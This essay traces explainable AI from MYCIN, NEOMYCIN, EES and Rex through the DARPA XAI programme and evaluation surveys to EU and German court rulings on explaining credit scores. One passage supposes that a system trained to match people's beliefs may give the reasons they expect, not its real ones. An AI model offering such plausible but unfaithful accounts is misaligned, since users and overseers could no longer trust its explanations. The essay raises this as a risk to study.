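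In one consultation, MYCIN displayed a question about whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor typed WHY. The reply listed three facts already established about the bacterium, including its rod shape and the result of a standard staining test. It then stated that if the patient had caught the infection elsewhere, there was strong evidence (0.8, where 1 is certainty) that the bacterium belonged to a particular family. A second WHY produced the rule that used the family to identify the species. MYCIN printed "You said so" when the doctor asked how it had established the staining result.

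These answers were almost guaranteed to be faithful, because MYCIN translated the same rule that it was about to apply. The programmers had built the rules from about 60 standard components, each with an English template. But according to *Explanation and dialogue* (Gilbert, 1989), such explanations were helpful for debugging and of limited value to most users.

### The tetracycline rule

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in January 1975, and by April one of its rules had puzzled him enough that he wrote an essay about it. The rule prohibited prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under 8 (under 7 in some of his accounts). In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that he knew what all the words meant but couldn't understand why the rule was correct.

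Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, fills in the missing steps:

1. Tetracycline binds to a child's growing bones and teeth, a process called chelation.
2. The child's permanent teeth become discoloured.
3. People don't want discoloured teeth.
4. The doctor should therefore choose another drug.

Someone who knows these steps also knows when to break the rule, which nobody could work out from the rule alone. If no other drug is available, the doctor should prescribe tetracycline and accept the stained teeth, because the infection might kill the child.

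MYCIN contained none of the middle steps, so opening it further would not have revealed them. This supports separability in concept, since the model was completely open and an intelligent reader was still baffled. But Clancey was baffled more by the medicine than by MYCIN, and he could have predicted exactly what the program would do with a six-year-old. He comprehended MYCIN in the sense of being able to predict it, but not in the sense of being able to use its advice sensibly.

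Clancey found that doctors often couldn't justify rules they believed and followed, or did so slowly and tentatively, so the missing steps were not simply an oversight. Doctors had no need to think about chelation each time they treated a child. Adding the steps also has no natural stopping point, because explaining chelation leads into the chemistry of bonding. Clancey suggests stopping where the explanation connects with something the listener already knows. Most people, for example, already know why black teeth are undesirable.

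An explanation for a rule can help even when it is wrong. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis by imagining that the bacteria eat the glucose. Biologists have discredited this explanation, but it is still a good way to remember the rule.

### Teaching from an unchanged set of rules

Clancey next tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. His tutoring program, GUIDON, was running by early 1979. As he explains in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (1986), he and his colleagues left MYCIN's knowledge base unchanged and put everything about teaching into a separate set of about 200 rules, which determined, for example, when to ask the student for a hypothesis and when to summarise.

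This division of labour worked very well in one respect. The researchers replaced the medical rules with those of SACON, a program that gave advice on structural engineering. After about an hour of small changes, GUIDON could question a student about the shape of a floor section.

A medical session went less well. The student suggested that a 34-year-old patient's infection might be *Neisseria meningitidis*, giving the patient's age as the reason. GUIDON replied that age was not evidence for this, although MYCIN had a rule that suggested *Neisseria* for patients between 15 and 55. MYCIN hadn't yet checked the rule's other conditions, so it had drawn no conclusion, and GUIDON could not tell that age was the condition that pointed to *Neisseria*. The student had made a reasonable guess from partial information, which MYCIN never did.

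The order of MYCIN's questions was also hard to learn from. In one consultation, it asked about heavy drinking, then about hospital infection, a throat condition and an ear condition, and then about removal of the spleen. The questions about drinking and the spleen concerned the same bacterium. A faithful explanation, that MYCIN tried the rules in the order people had entered them, would have taught a student nothing about diagnosis.

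### What NEOMYCIN had to restructure

Some of what students needed was in MYCIN's rules, but in a form that neither they nor GUIDON could recognise. Clancey and Letsinger, in *NEOMYCIN*, take apart a rule linking alcoholism to *Diplococcus pneumoniae*, a bacterium that can cause meningitis. It has five conditions, which look alike but do different jobs:

| Condition in MYCIN's rule | Its unstated purpose | Replacement in NEOMYCIN |
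|---|---|---|
| The infection is meningitis, and it is bacterial | Makes MYCIN settle general questions before specific ones | A hierarchy of diseases and a separate procedure for searching it |
| Only circumstantial evidence is available | Leaves cases with laboratory evidence to a twin rule, which gives alcoholism less weight | General rules for weighing the two kinds of evidence |
| The patient is at least 17 | Stops MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic | A separate rule that screens out pointless questions |
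| The patient is an alcoholic | Is the actual evidence for this bacterium | A rule linking evidence to disease |

Forty pairs of rules in MYCIN followed the same principle about circumstantial evidence, but the program contained no statement of it. It also had no record that *Diplococcus* is a bacterium.

Working out what MYCIN's conditions were for took many hours with the people who had written them. In the new program, NEOMYCIN, the researchers wrote the diagnostic procedure without any medical terms. They based it partly on recordings of Tim Beckett, a doctor with a talent for teaching, who told students to ask a couple of general questions before asking more specific ones. One of the procedure's rules is to look for two suspected diseases that differ in some feature and ask a question that distinguishes them. NEOMYCIN could therefore explain why it was asking a question by stating the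 hypothesis it was testing.

Part of this work reorganised the model without having to change its conclusions. Clancey says that combining the new procedure with the medical facts would produce rules very similar to MYCIN's. Other changes went beyond reorganisation. NEOMYCIN could jump to a hypothesis such as meningitis from a stiff neck and a headache, and it covered diseases that doctors might confuse with meningitis, because students have to learn when to suspect meningitis.

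This is good evidence against separability in design. MYCIN had done well in formal evaluations, so a team that judged it by its recommendations would have seen no reason to restructure it. The people working on communication found the problem and had to change the model to fix it. However, Clancey and colleagues were still developing the tutoring programs for NEOMYCIN in 1986, so the case for NEOMYCIN rested on GUIDON's failures rather than on students having learned more. NEOMYCIN also covered a wider subject, so better results would not have shown how much the restructuring contributed.

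Clancey wrote in 1993 that he should first have tried something simpler, which was to give students the original MYCIN and challenge them to find cases where it failed and explain why. By then he also thought that a design is a "glass box" only in relation to the practices of a community, much as Zednik argues that opacity depends on who is looking. On this view, some of the knowledge the students lacked was not in any program, such as why doctors classify diseases at all and how they settle disagreements.

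### Designing the explanation in

Other researchers looked for a general solution. William Swartout's *XPLAIN* starts from the observation that programmers use the knowledge that justifies a program while writing it but don't record that knowledge in the code, as with the tetracycline rule. Neches, Swartout and Moore's *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems* finds the same problem in expert systems generally, and argues that the missing knowledge makes them harder to maintain as well as to explain.

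Their solution was the Explainable Expert System, or EES, a framework for building programs that could justify their advice. Paris, in *Explainable Expert Systems*, the project's final report, describes how it worked:

1. Developers write down facts about the subject and general principles for solving problems, and keep the two apart. One medical principle is to find out whether a patient may be oversensitive to a drug before giving it, and to adjust the dose.
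2. An automatic program writer takes the system's overall goal and looks for a principle that would achieve it. It fills in the principle with specific facts, which creates smaller goals, and repeats the process. If no principle fits a goal, it restates the goal in equivalent terms.
3. The program writer records every step, so the finished system comes with a history of its own design.
4. When a user asks a question, an explanation planner draws on this history, the facts, the earlier conversation and an estimate of what the user knows. It chooses what to tell the user, and a text generator puts it into English.

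The main prototype advised people on how to improve Lisp programs. A conventional system would have contained a rule such as "replace SETQ with SETF" (both commands store a value) and could have explained its advice only by repeating the rule. The prototype derived this advice from the principle that to improve a program, one applies changes that increase the desired quality, in this case ease of maintenance.

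*Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991) shows what the system told one user. It recommended replacing SETQ with SETF and explained that SETQ works only for simple variables, while SETF works for any "generalized variable". It then defined that term because its record of the user indicated that the term was new to them. Paris admits that some programmers don't think SETF makes programs easier to maintain. But a programmer who reads the explanation can see what the advice assumes and reject it, which is what Clancey wanted doctors to be able to do with the tetracycline rule.

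EES only partly brings the two problems together. Swartout, Paris and Moore, in *Explanations in knowledge systems*, describe it as capturing the parts of a system's design that are important for explanation, so developers have to think about explanation from the beginning. But they can leave the choice of words, order and detail until somebody asks for an explanation. The strategies for explaining were also largely independent of a system's subject matter. Moore and Paris reused many of them in systems for diagnosing faults in a space station and in computer networks, and for helping doctors treat heart patients in intensive care.

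That is encouraging evidence that the method was practical for its inventors, but it doesn't show how well users understood the explanations. In *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, Wick (1994) calls XPLAIN's explanations excellent but thinks they suited engineers best. According to *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* (Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues), other developers were not eager to adopt EES. It required them to write down abstract principles that the system didn't need in order to give good advice, and few people are experts both in a subject and in communicating it.

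### Reconstructing an explanation afterwards

Michael Wick and William Thompson took the opposite approach with Rex (Reconstructive Explainer), which they introduced in *Reconstructive Explanation* (1989). They left the expert system as it was. In *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992), they argue that a good explanation often has to reorganise the program's reasoning substantially and add information, and that producing one is therefore a complex problem in its own right.

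Rex therefore separated the line of reasoning, which is how the program reached its conclusion, from the line of explanation, which is the route described to the user. The expert system first solved the problem as usual. A second process, with its own knowledge of the subject, then looked for a chain of causes leading from the facts of the case to that conclusion. Wick adds that if the original reasoning is too complicated for a particular user, the explainer could substitute a more understandable approach.

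Clancey had already written a small program that shows how much an explanation can differ from the reasoning it explains. The program restated the conditions of MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the usual course of an infection, in which bacteria enter the body, travel to a site and multiply there. For the alcoholism rule, it printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs when the patient breathes in secretions, and that it makes the patient more susceptible to infection. MYCIN had only checked the rule's conditions in order, with no step involving secretions or lungs.

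This program is evidence for separability in design, because it supplied medical reasons without any change to MYCIN's rules. Clancey argues for keeping these causes out of the rules because doctors can rarely confirm each step of an infection directly, and a student who always reasoned through the whole causal chain would be slow at diagnosis. He could add the justification for a rule afterwards, but he had to build NEOMYCIN to capture the strategy behind the rules.

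The main objection to reconstruction is that the reason it gives may not be the one the program used. Moore and Paris hold that people will trust an explanation only if it accurately reflects the system's knowledge and reasoning, and that the explainer must therefore work from the same knowledge the system used to solve the problem.

Suppose a programmer accidentally deletes MYCIN's alcoholism rule. The program may still warn about *Diplococcus* in a 34-year-old alcoholic with bacterial meningitis, because another rule suggests it for patients aged 15 to 55. An explainer with its own medical knowledge could wrongly attribute the warning to the patient's drinking. This explanation would be medically sound, but it would not show a doctor that the program had stopped taking alcohol into account.

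Wick replies that human experts also reconstruct their reasoning. They don't remember every step, so they combine what they remember with other knowledge, such as from textbooks, and this may be one reason their explanations are so good. Hatherley and colleagues have since defended explanations of learned models in a similar way. The argument shows that reconstruction is normal, but not that a reconstructed reason is true of the program.

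Wick also distinguishes world explanations, which are about the subject, such as how the heart works, from decision explanations, which are about the steps someone took to solve a problem. If a doctor wants to know how drinking can lead to meningitis, the story about secretions answers the question regardless of what MYCIN did. The objection applies when the doctor mistakes that story for an account of MYCIN's decision. Wick and Thompson also don't ignore the line of reasoning completely. An explainer that could cite only facts the program had used would avoid the mistake about alcohol.

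Wick and Thompson argue that their method significantly improves on traditional explanations, and others adopted it. Kühn and Birk, in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, applied it to plans for machining metal parts, without using the record of how their system had arrived at a plan. Wick reports that researchers at workshops in 1988 and 1990 argued heatedly over whether explanation was a primary task of expert systems, and that by 1993 most participants agreed it was. But their agreement is weak evidence about whether users understood more.

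Barzilay and colleagues object that Rex repeats much of the expert system's work because it has to find its own chain of causes. As a compromise, they propose that a communication specialist design a second, simpler description of the subject, which the expert system fills in as it reasons. They built such a program to recommend computer security measures. It reasoned with a five-part relation that included the defence, its location and the damage that would defeat it. The simpler description recorded only that a defence prevents some damage.

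In one case, the program generated an explanation that security measures at a site called Ramstein would stop anyone from replacing a data file, because they blocked the illegal logins that could lead to it. It could present the same content as a paragraph or as short statements with links to further questions. Unlike Rex, this method ties the explanation to what the system concluded. It also lets different people do the two jobs, provided they agree on the second description before the system runs.

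### What carries over to learned models

The seven-line credit rule poses a puzzle similar to that of the tetracycline rule. One line takes off 4 points when no date is recorded for the last credit inquiry, and a borrower can apply it without knowing why it is there. Clancey could ask the doctors who wrote MYCIN's rules for their reasons, but an algorithm picked this line because it fitted the data. An analyst might find a sensible reason for it in how lenders keep records, or might find only a correlation.

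The same difference limits how far anyone can copy NEOMYCIN. Clancey and Letsinger recovered purposes that people had built into the rules, such as not asking whether children are alcoholics. A neural network has structure too, but its parts needn't correspond to anything a person intended. A developer who wants a clearer structure may have to train a different network, as Gao and colleagues did with their sparse models. The warning from MYCIN's good evaluations still applies, because accurate answers don't guarantee that a model is organised in a way people can learn from.

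EES's approach is harder still to transfer to neural networks. EES could justify its advice because it derived its program from principles that people had written down. A developer can keep a complete record of a network's training, but that record consists of data and weight changes, with no principles to cite. Developers can, however, record the reasons for their own choices, such as why they required a credit model's risk score to rise with every late payment.

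Reconstruction is the easiest method to apply to learned models, but it is riskier with them than with hand-written rules. The doctor who wrote the alcoholism rule probably knew why alcoholics get this kind of meningitis, so an explainer that works from medical knowledge has a good chance of finding the reason for the rule. A network trained on hospital records may have linked the two because of how one hospital filled in its forms. A medically correct explanation about secretions would then hide the fault.

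Wick did see a use for reconstruction when a program had learned its rules from experience. An explainer that tried to justify those rules might reveal exceptions that the program had missed, so reconstruction would serve as a test of the model. If nobody can find a medical reason for a learned rule, either the rule is an accident of the data or the model has found something that doctors don't yet know, and someone has to investigate which.

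## Research programmes, surveys of practice and legal rules

Evidence on whether the two problems can be separated in practice has to come from organisations that divided the work or decided not to. DARPA's XAI programme is useful here because its planners named the problems separately and then had to choose who would work on each. According to XAITK, a website for the programme's software, DARPA drew up the plan in 2015 and the research ran from 2017 to 2021.

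In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha list three challenges: producing more explainable models, designing interfaces that explain them, and understanding what people need psychologically from an explanation. The first is close to opening the black box, and the second to making its results comprehensible. DARPA treated these two as different problems but assigned both to each of 11 development teams. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, worked on the third. It reviewed theories of explanation and helped design the tests for the other teams' systems.

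A single team could still do one job before the other. The team led by the University of California, Berkeley, planned to generate accurate explanations without any model of the user, and then to choose among them using a model of the user's beliefs. This is close to Dhurandhar's two stages. Charles River Analytics, which led another team, brought the user in earlier. Its method starts with concepts that users define and looks for them inside the network. It then adds or removes each concept to see how the network's output changes, builds a causal model from the results, and turns that model into a narrative. If users defined different concepts, the team would extract a different causal model.

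Gunning and Aha write that it would be convenient to measure explainability automatically, but that what matters is how much an explanation helps its users. The evaluation plan therefore compared people who worked with full, partial or no explanations, and people who used a standard system that couldn't produce explanations. The proposed measures included how satisfied people were and whether they could predict what the system would do.

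In a 2021 retrospective in the journal *Applied AI Letters*, Gunning and three colleagues report that about 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies. The programme also aimed to turn the psychological theories into a computational model of explanation, but this proved infeasible. The most effective teams mixed disciplines.

Dhurandhar had noted that nobody has an objective description of the user's mind, and the programme didn't produce a working computational substitute, even with a whole team working on the psychology. With a reliable model of what people understand, engineers could have tested explanations against it and seldom needed a psychologist. Without one, they have to test their explanations on people or work with someone who does.

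The finding about mixed teams supports the same conclusion, but it doesn't come from a controlled comparison. DARPA asked all 11 development teams to build both models and interfaces, so there were no teams building only one of the two to compare them with. The teams also chose different problems and methods, and the more mixed ones may have been stronger for other reasons. The experiments compared systems with and without explanations, which can show whether an explanation helps but not who should build it. A mixed team can also divide the work internally, as Berkeley's did. The finding is a reason to keep specialists in contact, but not to have every specialist do everything.

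### What researchers test

Most researchers don't work in programmes that require both opening black boxes and making the results comprehensible. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (Kim, Maathuis and Sent, 2024) describes a field divided by discipline. Machine learning researchers generate explanations, specialists in human-computer interaction study what users need, and cognitive scientists study how biases and personality affect how people take in explanations. Early work was mostly technical. This division would work well only if someone eventually tested the machine learning researchers' explanations on people.

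Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, looked at how often the inventors of a method do so themselves. They first sorted the qualities of a good explanation into three groups:

| Group | What to evaluate |
|---|---|
| Content | Faithfulness to the model; how much of its behaviour the explanation covers; whether identical inputs get identical explanations and similar inputs similar ones; contrast with other outcomes; how complex the features are |
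| Presentation | Length; format and organisation; information about certainty |
| User | Relevance to the user's needs; agreement with prior beliefs; how far the user can control the explanation |

The grouping fits the idea that the problems are separable in concept, but some qualities don't belong clearly to one group. Whether people can understand the features is classed as content, although it depends on who those people are. Length is classed as presentation, although cutting a list of ten rules to five usually changes the information it gives about the model.

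Nauta and colleagues then examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at 12 leading conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers evaluated their method only with examples that looked convincing. Another 58% included some quantitative evaluation, and 22% included a study with users (a paper could do both). Of the papers with user studies, 23%, or about 16 papers, tested domain experts. Quantitative evaluation became slightly more common over the period, while the share of papers with user studies stayed at around 20%.

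Nauta and colleagues found that agreement with prior beliefs was one of the two qualities of explanations that machine learning researchers measured most often. In a slightly larger set of papers, they list about 60 that compared explanations with what subject knowledge would lead one to expect. About 30 deleted features in order of their supposed importance to see whether the output changed, and only five scrambled the model's parameters. Many researchers were therefore measuring plausibility by computer, which doesn't test whether people understand an explanation or whether it is true of the model.

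Nauta and colleagues want developers to build measures of explanation quality into training, so that they optimise accuracy and interpretability together. This could work better than handling the two in sequence, but it would also make a bad measure more harmful. A system trained to agree with people's beliefs may learn to give the reasons they expect, whatever the model does.

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) give a much lower figure for tests with people. They worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned explainable AI or similar terms. Only 253 of these also mentioned some form of evaluation with people. After removing 16 that were off topic, they read the rest and found that 128 included a test of their method on people, or 0.7% of the original total.

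That percentage is almost certainly too low. The search covered only titles and abstracts, and looked for words such as "user" or "human" just before words such as "evaluation", "experiment" or "feedback". "Study" was not on the list, so the search would miss an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". The total also includes papers that use explanations for scientific discovery, where Suh and colleagues accept that a broad user test is probably unnecessary. They point out that a share ten times as large would still be only 7%. Nauta and colleagues' 22% is more reliable for new methods at leading conferences, because they checked the main text of each paper.

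Suh and colleagues found that 109 of the 237 relevant papers whose abstracts suggested an evaluation with people didn't contain one. Some of the 109 claimed that their method was explainable by design and so needed no test. This assumes that opening a black box also makes its results comprehensible, which the apartment-pricing experiments contradict. Others compared their explanations with labels that people had written earlier.

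Some of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part. Many tests only asked people whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an alternative that had obvious faults, such as grammatical errors. Such questions measure how people feel about an explanation, and those feelings can mislead, as in He and colleagues' loan experiment.

Researchers who start from the user can neglect the model in turn. Kim and colleagues reviewed 73 user studies and deliberately included those in which the AI system or its explanations were mock-ups, because people's reactions to a mock-up can still show what they prefer. But an invented explanation has no model to be faithful to. The studies were also hard to combine, because only 19 used an evaluation framework that another study in the sample also used.

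Both problems have been neglected, but the surveys don't show that separating them caused the neglect. Tests with people take time and money, doctors and pilots are hard to recruit, and conferences may reward new methods more than careful tests of old ones. A researcher who worked on both problems would face the same pressures. Knowing about the lack of testing doesn't seem to be enough to fix it. In 2017, the AI researcher Tim Miller and two colleagues criticised the field for building explanations without drawing on social science or testing them on people. Of the 11 papers in Suh and colleagues' sample that cited this criticism, five still had no test with people.

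### A second model for explaining the first

One way to divide the work is to build two models. In November 2026, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, set out a pattern they call a separate explanatory model. The production model does the task and can be as complex as the task requires. Beside it, developers maintain a simpler model that people can question and explore. Wick and Thompson's Rex was a forerunner, although Zhu and colleagues impose stricter conditions:

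1. Developers state what the explanatory model covers, what it assumes and what evidence supports it.
2. If it is supposed to explain the production model's behaviour, they compare the two models' predictions. They decide in advance how much disagreement is acceptable, including for particular subgroups and boundary cases, and tell users where the explanatory model is unreliable.
3. If it is supposed to explain the world, they need independent evidence about the world. Agreement with the production model is not enough.
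4. When the production model or the evidence changes, they review the explanatory model.

The condition about boundary cases is important for the bank. Suppose it keeps its neural network and uses a short rule to explain it, and the two disagree on 200 of 10,000 applications. Overall fidelity is then 98%. If 150 of the disagreements fall among the 1,000 applicants closest to the cut-off, fidelity for that group is only 85%. These applicants are the most likely to change the outcome by acting on what the bank tells them.

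The second condition is not enough, because two models can agree on every past application and still rely on different features. To check whether they do, the bank would have to test them on applications altered one feature at a time.

Zhu and colleagues don't present the pattern as a general answer. They warn that the second model costs money to check and maintain, and that people may mistake a simplification for the real mechanism. Much as Rudin would, they prefer an interpretable production model where it can meet the needs of both the task and the people who have to understand it. When a complex model performs better, the pattern lets developers optimise each model for its own purpose.

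This makes the two problems separable in design, but only partly. "First" in the paper's title means that developers decide early who needs to understand what, so that the decision can influence the design, even if they build the explanatory model later. The team that builds the production model therefore can't ignore the audience, and may have to keep particular records, for example, or run extra trials to find out why something works.

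There is no experimental evidence for the pattern as a whole. Zhu and colleagues cite LIME and two commercial tools that fit simpler models to black boxes. This is evidence that developers use the basic mechanism, but not that people understand more when all the conditions are met. They also work through two hypothetical projects, and acknowledge that judging their own designs could bias them. In one project, about a material for storing energy, they conclude that a separate explanatory model is needed only if the existing representations don't support the reasoning that scientists have to do.

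### Accurate and intelligible as separate requirements

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles of explainable AI in 2021. A system should give reasons for its outputs, the reasons should be meaningful to their audience, they should accurately reflect how the system produced the output, and the system should operate only within the limits of what it can reliably do. NIST lists "meaningful" and "explanation accuracy" separately because an explanation can be accurate without being meaningful to its audience, like the bank's printed weights, or meaningful without being accurate, like its letter about income.

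These principles are guidance, not law. Broniatowski (2021) uses research on how people think to defend a similar distinction in another NIST report, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. He reserves "explanation" for an account of the mechanism and "interpretation" for what an output means to someone making a decision. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation may be that the car detected an irregular flow of fuel, while the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

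On his reading of the experiments, people form a detailed representation and a simple "gist" at the same time, and tend to decide by the gist. They differ in how well they can get from one to the other, so he recommends adapting a system's output to different kinds of user. This supports separability in concept and suggests that adding detail to an explanation won't necessarily help a person decide. But the driver can rely on the light only because engineers made it respond to real faults.

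European courts have had to apply the distinction to a refused phone contract. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. She asked the agency how it had reached this result. It gave her a score and said it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. According to the Vienna court that later heard the case, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good.

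The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought that the agency should open its model to the customer by disclosing the data it had used about her, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this information, the agency should also provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers.

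In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU decided that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles a person subject to an automated decision to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The company has to give the explanation in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand why it was made.

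"Actually applied" means the account must be true of the system, and "intelligible" means the person must be able to follow it. The agency's statement about equal weights was easy to read but didn't explain the refusal, while the expert's formula might have been accurate but useless to her. The court also held that a system's complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. A lender who adopts a black box therefore has to find an explanation that is both accurate and clear.

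This goes further than the US rule on refusal notices, which doesn't require lenders to explain how the factors counted. The court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the person must be able to understand which data the company used and how.

The court suggested that an explanation might be enough if it tells the person how far different data would have changed the result. A bank can find this out by running altered applications, without understanding how its network works internally, so the law may let a company explain a decision while the model stays mostly closed. This helps an applicant who wants to qualify next time. It is less useful to someone who suspects discrimination, because the smallest change that would win approval may have nothing to do with the unlawful pattern.

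Checking for such a pattern may require access that the applicant doesn't get. When a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the protected information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. This arrangement resembles the doctor and patient in Doran and colleagues' example. The EU court rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would reveal trade secrets. But the judgment doesn't specify how anyone should establish that a reader has understood the explanation, so a company could decide that its letter is clear without testing it on a customer.

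### When one company holds the model and another sends the refusal

The Austrian case also involved a division of labour that was not designed to improve explanations. The phone operator dealt with the customer but could point to the credit agency for the reasons, because it didn't have the scoring model and didn't know them. The agency had the model but could point back to the operator, because the agency hadn't made the decision to refuse her.

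In April 2025, a German regional court held in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (LG Bayreuth, 2025) that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision. This applies if another company's choice to enter into, carry out or end a contract depends heavily on the score, even if that company formally makes the choice. If the company pays for the agency's services, the court presumes that the score heavily influenced its decision, unless someone shows otherwise. Since the right to an explanation applies to automated decisions, the ruling puts the duty to explain on the agency, which is able to open the model.

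In November 2025, the administrative court in Wiesbaden applied the right to an explanation in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, SCHUFA had given a consumer a score of 85.96%, and a lender then rejected their loan application. The court found SCHUFA's generic explanation unlawful because it didn't set out the specific factors and weights behind the score, and it required the data protection authority to enforce fuller disclosure. The EU court's standard also requires SCHUFA to present those factors and weights in a form the consumer can understand.
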